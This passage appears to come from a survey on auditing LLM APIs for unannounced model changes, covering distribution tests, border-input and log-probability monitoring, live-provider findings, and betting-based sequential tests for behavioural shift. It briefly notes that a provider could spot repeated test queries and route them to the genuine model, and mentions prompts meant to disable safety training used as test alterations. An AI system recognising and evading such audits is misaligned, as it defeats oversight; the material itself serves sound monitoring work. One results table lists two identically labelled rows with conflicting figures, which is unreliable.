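Other groups found the test less effective. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, repeated it against 8-bit copies of smaller models and found power below 20%, usually around 5%. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tried it on 290 altered copies of five small models, many of them only slightly altered. A changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the alteration was deleting weights, the test became reliable only once half of them were gone.

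In the same comparison, 100 multiple-choice algebra questions did considerably better, separating changed from unchanged models 88% of the time. Miao and colleagues' lists provide similar evidence. If an auditor only wants to know whether anything changed, short answers from a fixed set of options seem more efficient than free text. MMD's advantage is that it works on the prompts the auditor cares about, including ones with no right answer.

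A single audit costs little, but the cost of continuous monitoring adds up. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* estimates that hourly sampling for the Hamming test costs $146 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. By its token counts, that covers one reply per prompt each hour, so collecting ten replies per prompt takes ten hours. Single-token monitoring, covered in the next section, is roughly a thousand times cheaper.

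### The Llama audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues also tested commercial services. In the summer of 2024 they collected replies from 31 endpoints at nine companies selling access to four Llama models, and compared them with replies from the weights Meta had published. The test flagged 11 endpoints, four from Amazon Bedrock, four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. These results describe the services as they were then. One of the nine companies, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during data collection.

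The rule flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the half-precision weights at the 1% level in at least half of ten repeated samples. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the 11 flags. The other 20 endpoints could still differ from the reference weights, since the rule would nearly always have passed an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B.

Each audit cost less than a dollar. On the most expensive endpoint, Azure's Llama 3 70B, the Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14 and a set of chat prompts cost $0.93. On the cheapest endpoint, the Wikipedia, chat and coding prompts together cost less than $0.02.

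The MMD is a distance, so it also gives some idea of how much two versions differ. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's replies were also noticeably less varied than those from the published model. The distance alone doesn't prove that Perplexity was using different weights, because a lower temperature would also make replies less varied, and the test almost always detects a large difference in temperature.

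The MMD between two endpoints was a modest guide to differences in quality, explaining about 39% of the variation in score gaps on 20 programming problems (R² = 0.392). It could not show which endpoint was better. Azure's Llama 3.1 8B solved 72% of the problems and Groq's solved 26%, compared with 67% for Meta's weights at full precision. Some pairs had a large MMD but equally poor scores, because programs can fail in many ways. Perplexity's version wrote plausible code that failed, while the 4-bit copy sometimes produced a word followed by a string of exclamation marks.

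A change that is hard to detect with the Hamming test can still greatly reduce a model's performance. In the same data, half precision reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on these problems from 67% to 39%, yet it was the hardest change to detect with the test on the Wikipedia prompts.

### Comparing one measurable feature at a time

Another way to handle long replies is to reduce each one to a number, such as its word count, and compare the two sets of numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this without assuming a particular shape for either distribution. For each length, it calculates the share of each version's replies that are no longer than that length. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

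Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, applied the test to about a dozen features, including word count, vocabulary range, reading ease and how positive the text sounds. They had five older OpenAI models each write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. Word count and the proportion of long words separated the models as well as the more elaborate psychological measures did. The count of common verbs was unreliable at every sample size.

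To measure sensitivity, researchers mixed texts from two successive models and gradually replaced one model's texts with the other's. With 11,000 texts in each set, comparing word counts detected a 3-percentage-point shift in the mixture 97% of the time but never detected a 2-point shift. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2-point shift 84% of the time.

The test's threshold explains most of this. For n texts in each set, the largest gap must exceed roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) to be significant at the 5% level. With 11,000 texts per set, the threshold is 1.8 percentage points, but a one-point shift in the mixture can produce a true gap of at most one point. With 250 replies per version, the threshold is about 12 points, so a small audit can detect only a fairly large change in length. The same sample might be enough for MMD, which uses the whole text.

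The results are probably a little cleaner than a real auditor would get, because the two sets seem to have shared most of their texts, which would remove much of the sampling noise. With independent samples, a test at the 5% level should occasionally reject even when the shift is tiny, but for many of the features it never did. One comparison of slightly different mixtures gave a p-value of 1.000.

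An advantage of this approach is that the auditor learns which feature changed. Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3 70B's instructions telling it to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever". A reader would not have noticed the effect in a single book review, but the average sentiment score across 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A line about the brightest and happiest model also lowered the score, to 0.48. A test that reported only a difference between the distributions would not have shown that both lines lowered sentiment.

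Dima and colleagues ran a separate test on each of a dozen features, so they divided the 5% threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) and reported a change if any feature met the stricter threshold. This did nearly as well as using the best single feature, and they did not need to know in advance which feature that was.

### Ranking replies against a local copy

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test needs just one API reply per prompt, because a local copy of the reference model does most of the work. It runs as follows:

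1. Send a prompt to the API once, and generate 100 replies to it with the local copy.
2. Score all 101 replies. For each token, find its place in the local model's ordering of possible next tokens, where 1 is the most probable. Take the logarithm of that place and average over the reply. A high score means that the reply contains tokens the local model considers unlikely.
3. Record the share of local replies that score lower than the API's reply, breaking ties at random.
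4. Repeat for 100 prompts.

If the API runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the local ranking, so the 100 shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API runs a cruder copy that picks odd tokens slightly more often, the shares bunch towards 1. A Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared departures from an even spread and converts the total into a p-value.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with the Hamming test, limiting each to 100 API calls. They averaged each test's power over mixtures in which the share of replies from an altered model ranged from none to all. For 4-bit copies, the rank test averaged 39% to 64%, depending on the model, and the Hamming test 21% to 63%. For hidden instructions meant to switch off a model's safety training, the rank test averaged 86% to 90% and the Hamming test 75% to 82%. Both tests mostly missed 8-bit copies.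 The comparison somewhat favours the rank test, which spread its calls over 100 prompts and used 10,000 local replies. The Hamming test had ten prompts, fewer than half the number Gao and colleagues normally use.

Sending each prompt only once also makes the audit hard for a provider to spot. A dishonest provider could recognise ten identical requests in a row as a test and route them to the genuine model, but 100 ordinary questions look like normal traffic.

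*DiFR* (2025) notes that the rank test needs the reference model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, while MMD needs only samples. Auditors can therefore use the rank test only if the reference model has open weights and they have the hardware to run a local copy. They can check whether a company's Llama endpoint still matches Meta's weights after an update, but they cannot use the test to compare two versions of Claude or GPT.

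### What a rejection means

A rejection means that the replies to these prompts, with these settings and during this period, probably came from two different distributions. *AgentProv* shows that this can happen when the model itself has not changed. Wang and colleagues took five small open-weight models and, without changing the weights, added a system message of one of three lengths. Across these 15 cases, the Hamming test rejected 10 times and the rank test 8 times. For three of the five models, a message consisting of a single space made the Hamming test reject.

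Wang and colleagues count these rejections as false alarms because they want to identify the model, and the model had not changed. The rejections are still correct if the question is whether the replies have the same distribution. Most customers would also want to know about a new system prompt, since it can change the replies as much as new weights can. But this evidence does not justify accusing a provider of swapping models.

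The paper's own test is based on which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, and it rejected in only 1 of the 15 cases. It accepted as genuine seven of nine endpoints sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. The rank test accepted two and the Hamming test one, and nobody outside the companies knows which verdicts are right.

Five of the nine endpoints billed for more prompt tokens than the auditors had sent, which suggests hidden instructions. An auditor comparing two versions can send the same prompt to both and compare the billed token counts. If the counts differ, the provider may have changed the instructions around the prompt or the way the model divides text into tokens.

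Hardware can also affect the result. When Zhu and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 3B on two types of graphics processor, the Hamming test rejected the hypothesis that the outputs came from the same distribution 14% of the time, against an intended 5%. Some of the extra rejections could reflect real differences in the distributions, because different chips round numbers differently. An auditor can estimate how often the test will reject when the model hasn't changed by comparing two batches from the same model, collected on different days.

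Rejection on a few prompts does not show that two versions differ on others. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared six third-party services with an official one and rejected all six, while a second sample from the official service passed. It limits its conclusion to the 12 contexts it tested and to the settings and dates used to collect the samples.

The MMD is an average over prompts, so the auditor can start finding out what changed by reading the replies to the prompts that contributed most to it. Sampling fresh replies to the same prompts will show how much of the measured difference was due to chance.

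## How cheaply can an unannounced change be noticed?

An auditor has to test a service repeatedly to catch unannounced changes, so the price of each test matters more than in a single audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that DailyBench, a project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. The cheapest methods send a prompt of one or two tokens and use only the first token of the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of a model with these methods cost a few dollars a year or less.

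### Why a near-tie magnifies a small change

At a temperature of zero, a model always outputs its most probable token, so a small change to the model usually doesn't change the first token of its reply. The exception is a prompt for which two or more first tokens are tied as most probable. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* calls such a prompt a border input.

Suppose "blue" and "green" are equally probable, and an update makes "blue" 1% more probable relative to "green". Lowering the temperature magnifies this difference, because sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T. The last column uses the earlier formula for comparing two rates with 80% power.

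| Temperature | Share of "blue" before | Share of "blue" after | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | about 630,000 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | about 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.0% | about 66 |

At a temperature of 0.001, the updated model would answer "blue" almost every time. But if the older version had already favoured "blue" by 60 to 40, low temperatures would hide the update, because both versions would give only "blue".

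For two competing tokens, the general result reduces to one formula:

SNR² = p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²

Here p is the probability of "blue" at temperature T, and the update changes the difference between the two tokens' raw scores (logits) by δ, which is about 0.01 in the example. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of a single reply, and the number of replies an auditor needs is proportional to 1/SNR².

As T approaches zero, (δ/T)² grows without limit. In a tie, p stays at one half, so the whole expression grows too and even a tiny change becomes easy to detect. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than (δ/T)² grows, so the signal vanishes. The researchers call this split a phase transition. They prove it for very small changes to the weights and ties among any number of tokens, and it holds for almost every direction in which the weights could move.

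Ties between logits are common in practice because computers round, though they would almost never occur if logits were exact numbers. In bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so two close logits often round to the same value.

Rounding also explains why a model can give different replies to the same prompt at a temperature of zero. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other customers are sending requests, and the batch size can change the order of the additions.

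The lab asked an open-weight Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The formula treats the choice between tied tokens as a random draw, but on a real server this rounding noise probably determines it. This makes little difference to an auditor, because an update that moves the scores by more than the noise makes the server pick the same token every time.

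A provider could remove the noise with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 replies were identical. Border inputs would then disappear, but auditors would not need them, because any difference between two replies at temperature zero would show that something had changed. The obstacle is that such software is slower. The lab's version took 42 seconds to serve a set of requests that normally took 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later implementation.

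### Finding ties and watching them

The method built on this idea is B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. It has three steps:

1. Send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Send five of these border inputs 50 times each, and store the replies as a reference.
3. At each later check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the new replies with the reference.

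Three replies to a prompt with two possible answers will include both answers 75% of the time if the answers are equally likely, but only about 2% of the time if the split is 992 to 8. The search therefore mostly finds prompts near an even tie, which are the most sensitive.

The simplest way to compare the replies is to report a change whenever a token appears in one set but not the other. With 50 reference replies, this rule would almost never miss a change from an even tie to a single token, but it can raise false alarms when there are few new replies. If the model hasn't changed, n new replies from an even two-way tie all land on the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 25% for three replies and about 0.2% for ten. For an even three-way tie, the chance that ten replies omit at least one token is 5%. With three replies to each of five prompts with even two-way ties, an unchanged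 model would produce at least one mismatch in 76% of checks.

In their experiments, the researchers therefore measured the total variation distance between the old and new replies to each prompt and averaged it over the five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, three new replies score 0.17 when they divide two to one and 0.5 when they are identical. An unchanged model would average 0.25 in the long run, and would score 0.5 on all five prompts in about one check in 1,000. A model that now always returns the same one of the two tokens for each prompt scores 0.5 at every check. The score is higher still if a token that was never in the reference has replaced both.

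At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, checking hourly would still produce about nine false alarms a year. On live services, the researchers counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. This filters out unlucky samples, but it delays the alarm by four days and misses any fault the provider fixes before then.

### Results on altered models and live services

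To measure a detection method's sensitivity, an auditor needs models with changes of known size. TinyChange, a benchmark from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, provides these by altering small open-weight models in graded amounts. The alterations are fine-tuning for one or more steps, deleting a fraction of the weights, and adding random noise to all the weights. The fine-tuning data are real users' conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what the models already produce, which makes the change hard to detect.

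The results use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On altered copies of nine models, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports these figures for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| B3IT | $2.20 | 0.90 |
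| MMD test on free text, at temperature zero | about the same | 0.61 |
| MMD test on free text, at temperature zero | $67 | 0.88 |

B3IT still reached an AUC of 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step on one extra conversation. For a fixed number of requests, more prompts worked better than more replies per prompt, and five prompts sent ten times each beat one prompt sent 50 times. The AUC summarises performance over all alarm thresholds, so an auditor still has to measure the false alarm rate at the threshold they choose.

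The researchers then searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, trying up to 1,000 prompts on each, and found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. Trying 2,000 prompts, and paying for extra reasoning tokens where a model would not answer without them, raised this to 78%. All 131 endpoints were cheap, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens. In an earlier search, which included some more expensive models, the researchers found border inputs on only 53 of 93 endpoints. They found them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but not in nearly 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock.

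The researchers monitored those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One appears in a public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two more affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the providers Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. The researchers suspect that both companies replaced the model, because Together AI had redirected requests for it to a newer version on January 23. This is weak evidence because it concerns a different company. The other five changes are unexplained.

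Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per year for each of these endpoints, and finding the border inputs cost less than half a cent per endpoint. But an auditor has to repeat the search after each change, because border inputs are specific to each model. The odds that a prompt was a border input on one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was also a border input for the same model at another provider, but only 1.07 times as high if it was one for a different model.

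B3IT needs a temperature at or near zero, which Anthropic's API and at least one GPT-5 model do not allow. For models that always reason before answering, it also needs the first word of the reasoning, and it failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hid this text. As of December 2026, the method therefore suits open-weight models on third-party services much better than the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

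Where the provider allows a choice of temperature, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls, but at exactly zero many endpoints depart from that limit. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, presents this as unexplained and doubts that special handling of zero fully accounts for it. It is safest to use the same temperature for the search, the reference replies and every later check.

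### When the service returns token probabilities

A single sampled token shows which candidate was chosen, but not by what margin. If the API also returns log-probabilities, the auditor can see the margin and doesn't need the candidates to be tied. Log-probability tracking sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The same rounding noise makes these values vary between requests, so the auditor averages each candidate's value over about ten requests before a possible change and ten after. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between those means, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

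*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered copies of five models, at a cost of $0.14 a year. That price covers one request an hour, so a full test of ten requests takes ten hours to collect. Running the full test every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, not far below the price of B3IT. The method's main advantage is that it needs no search for suitable prompts, because almost any prompt works. The longest prompt tried, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about one percentage point over the shortest.

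The method reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024. It and the other methods in the comparison had more trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. For the smallest model, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Providers and their customers use LoRA widely, so this weakness matters in practice.

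The method needs log-probabilities, which only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter (23%) returned. Providers can also make the requests more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which would make a one-token request about twelve times as expensive.

The four-month study of live services used a very strict rule to flag its 37 suspected changes. Each hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. The provider Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none across 19 endpoints. A rule this strict should produce few false alarms, but it can miss gradual or modest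 changes, so OpenAI's models may still have changed.

### A fixed set of prompts at ordinary temperatures

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that needs neither ties nor token probabilities. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, repeating each prompt in a fixed set many times. It embeds the first token of each reply and measures the energy distance between the new embeddings and a stored baseline. The energy distance resembles the MMD but averages distances between replies instead of similarities. A permutation test turns the result into a p-value, and the system accumulates evidence over successive checks before it reports a change.

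Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor by altering a model on their own server. They switched to another model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit weights, and the monitor reported each change at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but it had made only a few checks before each change, so the tests are weak evidence of how many to expect in a year.

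Stability Monitor needs 800 requests per check, compared with 15 for B3IT, but it can use the same prompts for every model, keep using them after a change, and work at temperatures other than zero. For a closed model with a fixed temperature, an auditor can realistically use either a system like this or the list-choice audit that Miao and colleagues ran with 250 requests.

### What set off the alarm?

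All three methods detect a difference in the first token without identifying its cause, which could be new weights, cruder quantization, a new system prompt, a routing fault or different hardware. Outsiders can sometimes rule out some of these. In one change that log-probability tracking flagged on the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial edit to the tokenizer. A changelog may identify the cause, as it did for the Mistral model, and providers occasionally answer questions. When Stability Monitor correctly reported a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company told Leshin and colleagues that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. The model itself had apparently not changed.

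Repeated alarms may have a similar cause. In November 2025, nearly every check of the open-weight model Kimi K2 on the provider DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over machines with different chips or software, so that each check sampled a different mixture of machines. It is unlikely to have installed new weights every few hours.

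Server load could cause false alarms in the same way, because it changes batch sizes. If an auditor collects all the reference replies at a quiet hour, a near-tie might split differently at a busy one. Collecting the reference replies over several days, including a weekend, would build that variation into the baseline.

Infrastructure faults can also degrade a model's output without any change to its weights, as three bugs did to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted output on some of the company's Google chips, and the third was a compiler error that affected how the software selected tokens. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the corrupted output included Thai or Chinese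 characters in the middle of English replies. The company's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

First-token monitoring might not have caught these bugs either. The routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on August 5, and 16% in its worst hour on August 31. Suppose two first tokens were equally likely on the correct servers, and the wrong servers always chose the same one. At the peak, an auditor would have seen a split of 58 to 42 instead of 50 to 50, and detecting that on one prompt takes about 600 replies before the change and 600 after. At 0.8%, it would take about 245,000 each. B3IT is efficient when every request reaches the changed model, but a fault that affects a small share of traffic shifts the split only slightly. First-token monitoring would also miss stray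 characters that appear later in a reply.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. An auditor's requests might therefore have hit the faulty servers far more or far less often than the average customer's. Sending the requests from several accounts and as separate conversations would help.

### A sensitive alarm and a change that matters

None of these alarms shows that behaviour users care about has changed. The prompts are chosen for their sensitivity or low cost, and a different first token in reply to the letter "x" affects nobody. B3IT often detects training on one extra conversation, a change few customers would notice. A bigger score also doesn't mean a bigger change in behaviour. Once a tie has collapsed, the distance is 0.5 whether the provider has adjusted the weights slightly or retrained the model to give dangerous medical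 advice.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that providers should disclose any systematic change in output, because even an infrastructure change can break a customer's software or prevent a researcher from reproducing an experiment. This is a good reason to detect changes, but an auditor who detects one still doesn't know whether the service has become less safe or less useful.

Users can also notice a serious decline that API monitoring would miss. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep replies short. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered two models' scores by 3%. The API was unaffected, so an auditor monitoring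 it would have had nothing to detect. Three incidents in 2025 with xAI's model Grok on the social network X involved altered system prompts, and monitoring Grok's API might have missed them for the same reason.

An unannounced change usually removes the older version, so a cheap monitor is most useful when the auditor also keeps saved replies to prompts that matter, such as medical questions or coding tasks. The auditor refreshes these replies from time to time while the monitor has raised no alarm. After an alarm, the auditor sends the same prompts to the new version and compares its replies with the saved ones.

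## How can one behaviour be checked again and again without piling up false alarms?

An auditor who tests a service every week at a 5% false alarm rate will probably raise a false alarm within a few months. If the tests are independent and nothing changes, the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) after 20 tests and 93% after a year. The auditor still has to keep testing, because the provider can change the model after any test, and as *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) observes, nothing in an old result shows that it has expired.

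One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of 20 planned tests a false alarm rate of 0.25%. But each test then needs more data. To detect a rise in refusals from 20% to 30% with 80% power, the auditor needs about 550 replies from each version for each test, instead of 290. The auditor also has to know in advance how many tests there will be.

Adding new replies to the old ones and testing the whole collection again saves data but raises the false alarm rate. In a comparison of two averages, testing after each of ten equal batches raises a 5% rate to about 19%, and testing after each of a hundred raises it to about 37%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking the p-value is certain to see it fall below 5% eventually.

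### Betting against the null hypothesis

Testing by betting lets the auditor check the results after every prompt. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before seeing each pair of replies, the auditor bets on how the two versions will differ, and the outcome multiplies the wealth by some factor. The auditor may choose any bet as long as the factor can't be negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

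Suppose the auditor suspects that the newer version refuses more often. They send the same prompt to both versions and stake half their wealth. Their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if only the newer version refuses, by 0.5 if only the older one does, and by 1 if both refuse or neither does. When the two versions have the same refusal rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so the multiplier averages exactly 1 and the auditor can't expect to gain wealth.

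If the newer version does refuse more, the wealth tends to grow exponentially. The auditor raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate they accept. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the wealth grew by a steady factor of 1.1 per prompt, it would reach 19.2 after 31 prompts and 21.1 after 32, so the alarm would come at the 32nd prompt.

Ville's inequality guarantees the false alarm rate:

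P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true

To see why, suppose the auditor stops betting once their wealth reaches 20. Their final wealth still averages at most 1, because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable. If more than 5% of such audits ended at 20 or above, the average would exceed 1. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality that holds for all moments at once, whereas the ordinary inequality bounds the same probability at a single moment. Statisticians call a wealth record with this guarantee an e-process.

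The 5% therefore covers the whole audit, however often the auditor looks and whenever they stop. The auditor can also use past replies to choose the next bet. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems* lets the auditor choose prompts this way too, in a test of whether a model falls below a set standard on any sizeable group of inputs. It warns that passing such an audit proves little if the auditor was bad at finding weak spots.

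A valid bet can still be slow to detect a change if the stake is poorly chosen. If the true refusal rates are 20% and 60% on every prompt, staking half the wealth each time leads to an alarm after about 22 prompts on average. If they are 20% and 30%, the wealth barely grows with the same stake, because it takes 1.7 wins to make up for one loss and wins are only 1.7 times as common as losses. A stake of 26% would lead to an alarm after roughly 225 prompts, but the auditor would have to know the rates to choose it.

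E-processes let a tester stop at any time, but they often lose a substantial amount of power when the maximum sample size is fixed, according to *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026). For a single audit with a known number of replies, an ordinary test is usually the better choice.

### Learning what to bet on

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let a small neural network choose the bets. The auditor sends each prompt to both versions and gives each reply a behaviour score between 0 and 1. Let b be the older version's score and b′ the newer one's. The network, φ, turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5, and the wealth is multiplied by

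S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the auditor will accept. When ε is zero, the denominator is 1, so if φ is 0.2 for an older reply and −0.2 for a newer one, the wealth grows by 40%.

The bet is fair for any φ because, if both versions produce the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and S averages 1. The network trains on the scores from earlier prompts to make wealth grow as fast as possible, then bets on new scores. If it also trained on the current scores, wealth could grow just from fitting sampling noise, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

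Because φ can respond to any pattern in the scores, the test can detect changes that an average hides. A version that scores 0.1 on every reply has the same average toxicity as one that scores 0 on nine replies out of ten and 1 on the tenth, but the second is much more worrying. However, the test pools all prompts, so if the newer version became ruder about politics and more polite about sport by the same amount, the pooled distribution of scores might stay the same and the test would miss both changes.

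Richter and colleagues first tried the test with zero tolerance on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 unsafe replies and saved ten copies during training, so that some had changed much more than others. The models then continued passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to toxic language. Perspective API, a classifier made by Google's Jigsaw unit, scored the continuations for toxicity.

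With up to 2,000 prompts per audit, the test detected even the copies closest to the original Llama 3 in almost 80% of 48 audits. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect copies that had changed more. When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% throughout audits of 4,000 prompts. They also compared each of the ten altered Llama copies with itself 24 times, which produced two false alarms in 240 audits.

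Their comparison with an ordinary test is less conclusive. They applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to all the scores so far after every 25 prompts, and it raised false alarms in 8.3% of audits for two models and in none for the third. The betting test raised them in 4.2%, 0% and 0%. But 8.3% is only two audits out of 24, which would happen fairly often at a true rate of 5%. Testing up to 160 times should have inflated the rate far more, so the mathematics is a better reason than this experiment to avoid repeating an ordinary test. The ordinary test may have been conservative here because both sets of replies answered the same prompts, so their scores rose and fell together.

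### How much change to tolerate

With zero tolerance and enough prompts, the test will detect any difference in scores that the network can learn, even one too small to matter. A positive tolerance ε divides the auditor's wealth by exp(ε) at every prompt, which reduces it by about 0.4% when ε is 0.0038 and 7.3% when ε is 0.076. Wealth then grows only if the network's bets gain more than this reduction.

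Richter and colleagues measure the size of a change by the neural net distance, which is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the factor averages at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the false alarm guarantee covers every change up to the tolerance ε.

They tested this on five copies of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, translation and describing code. The training did not target toxicity, but average toxicity rose in all five. The lowest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance between Llama 3 and itself with other sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7. The highest, 0.076, was the distance to a copy trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, every audit of 4,000 prompts detected the change, for all five copies. Detection became rarer as the tolerance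 approached a copy's estimated distance from the original, and mostly stopped beyond it.

For one copy, 3 of 24 audits raised an alarm at two tolerances above its estimated distance. That could be chance, since a true alarm rate of 5% would give three or more alarms about 12% of the time. The estimate could also have been too low.

The translation experiments show how much the choice of tolerance matters. Richter and colleagues imagined a developer who wants an alarm only if translations change more than they would under a different style of prompt. They set the tolerance at about 0.0072, the distance they measured between Llama 3 8B's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and the test detected a difference in nearly all 32 audits after only 100 prompts. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with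 a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 for Llama 3 and 0.30 for Aya.

With larger models, the same rule gave a tolerance of 0.0604, because worked examples changed the translations of Llama 3 70B much more. Ten audits of up to 600 prompts found no difference between that model and Aya-23-35B, although Aya's average score was 55% higher (0.123 against 0.079). This may well be correct by the developer's rule, but few people who need translations would call the difference negligible. A tolerance based on how much a model already varies will be widest for the models that vary most.

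The neural net distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the altered Llama models, the estimate was still rising when Richter and colleagues ran out of prompts, because the network was still getting better at distinguishing the outputs. A tolerance estimated from a short run can therefore be too strict for a long audit. The distance is also hard to interpret, since nobody can work out from a value of 0.0038 how much more often a model would insult people.

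### Tolerances in percentage points

When replies are either right or wrong, the auditor can state the tolerance in percentage points of accuracy. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting tests to decide whether an update improved accuracy by more than the tolerance, worsened it by more than the tolerance, or changed it by no more than the tolerance. Richter's test has no third verdict. It can only raise an alarm or continue, so without an alarm the auditor can't tell whether the change is small or the test has used too few prompts.

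This method needs people to mark answers, so it aims to use as few marks as possible. An LLM judge first predicts which version answered each prompt correctly, and the method chooses which prompts to send to a person. In simulations with 3,000 prompts, a tolerance of 5 points and a true gain of 7 points, it needed 1,535 human marks when the judge was 84% accurate and 518 when it was 99.9% accurate. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, marking prompts at random without a judge took 5.4 times as many marks.

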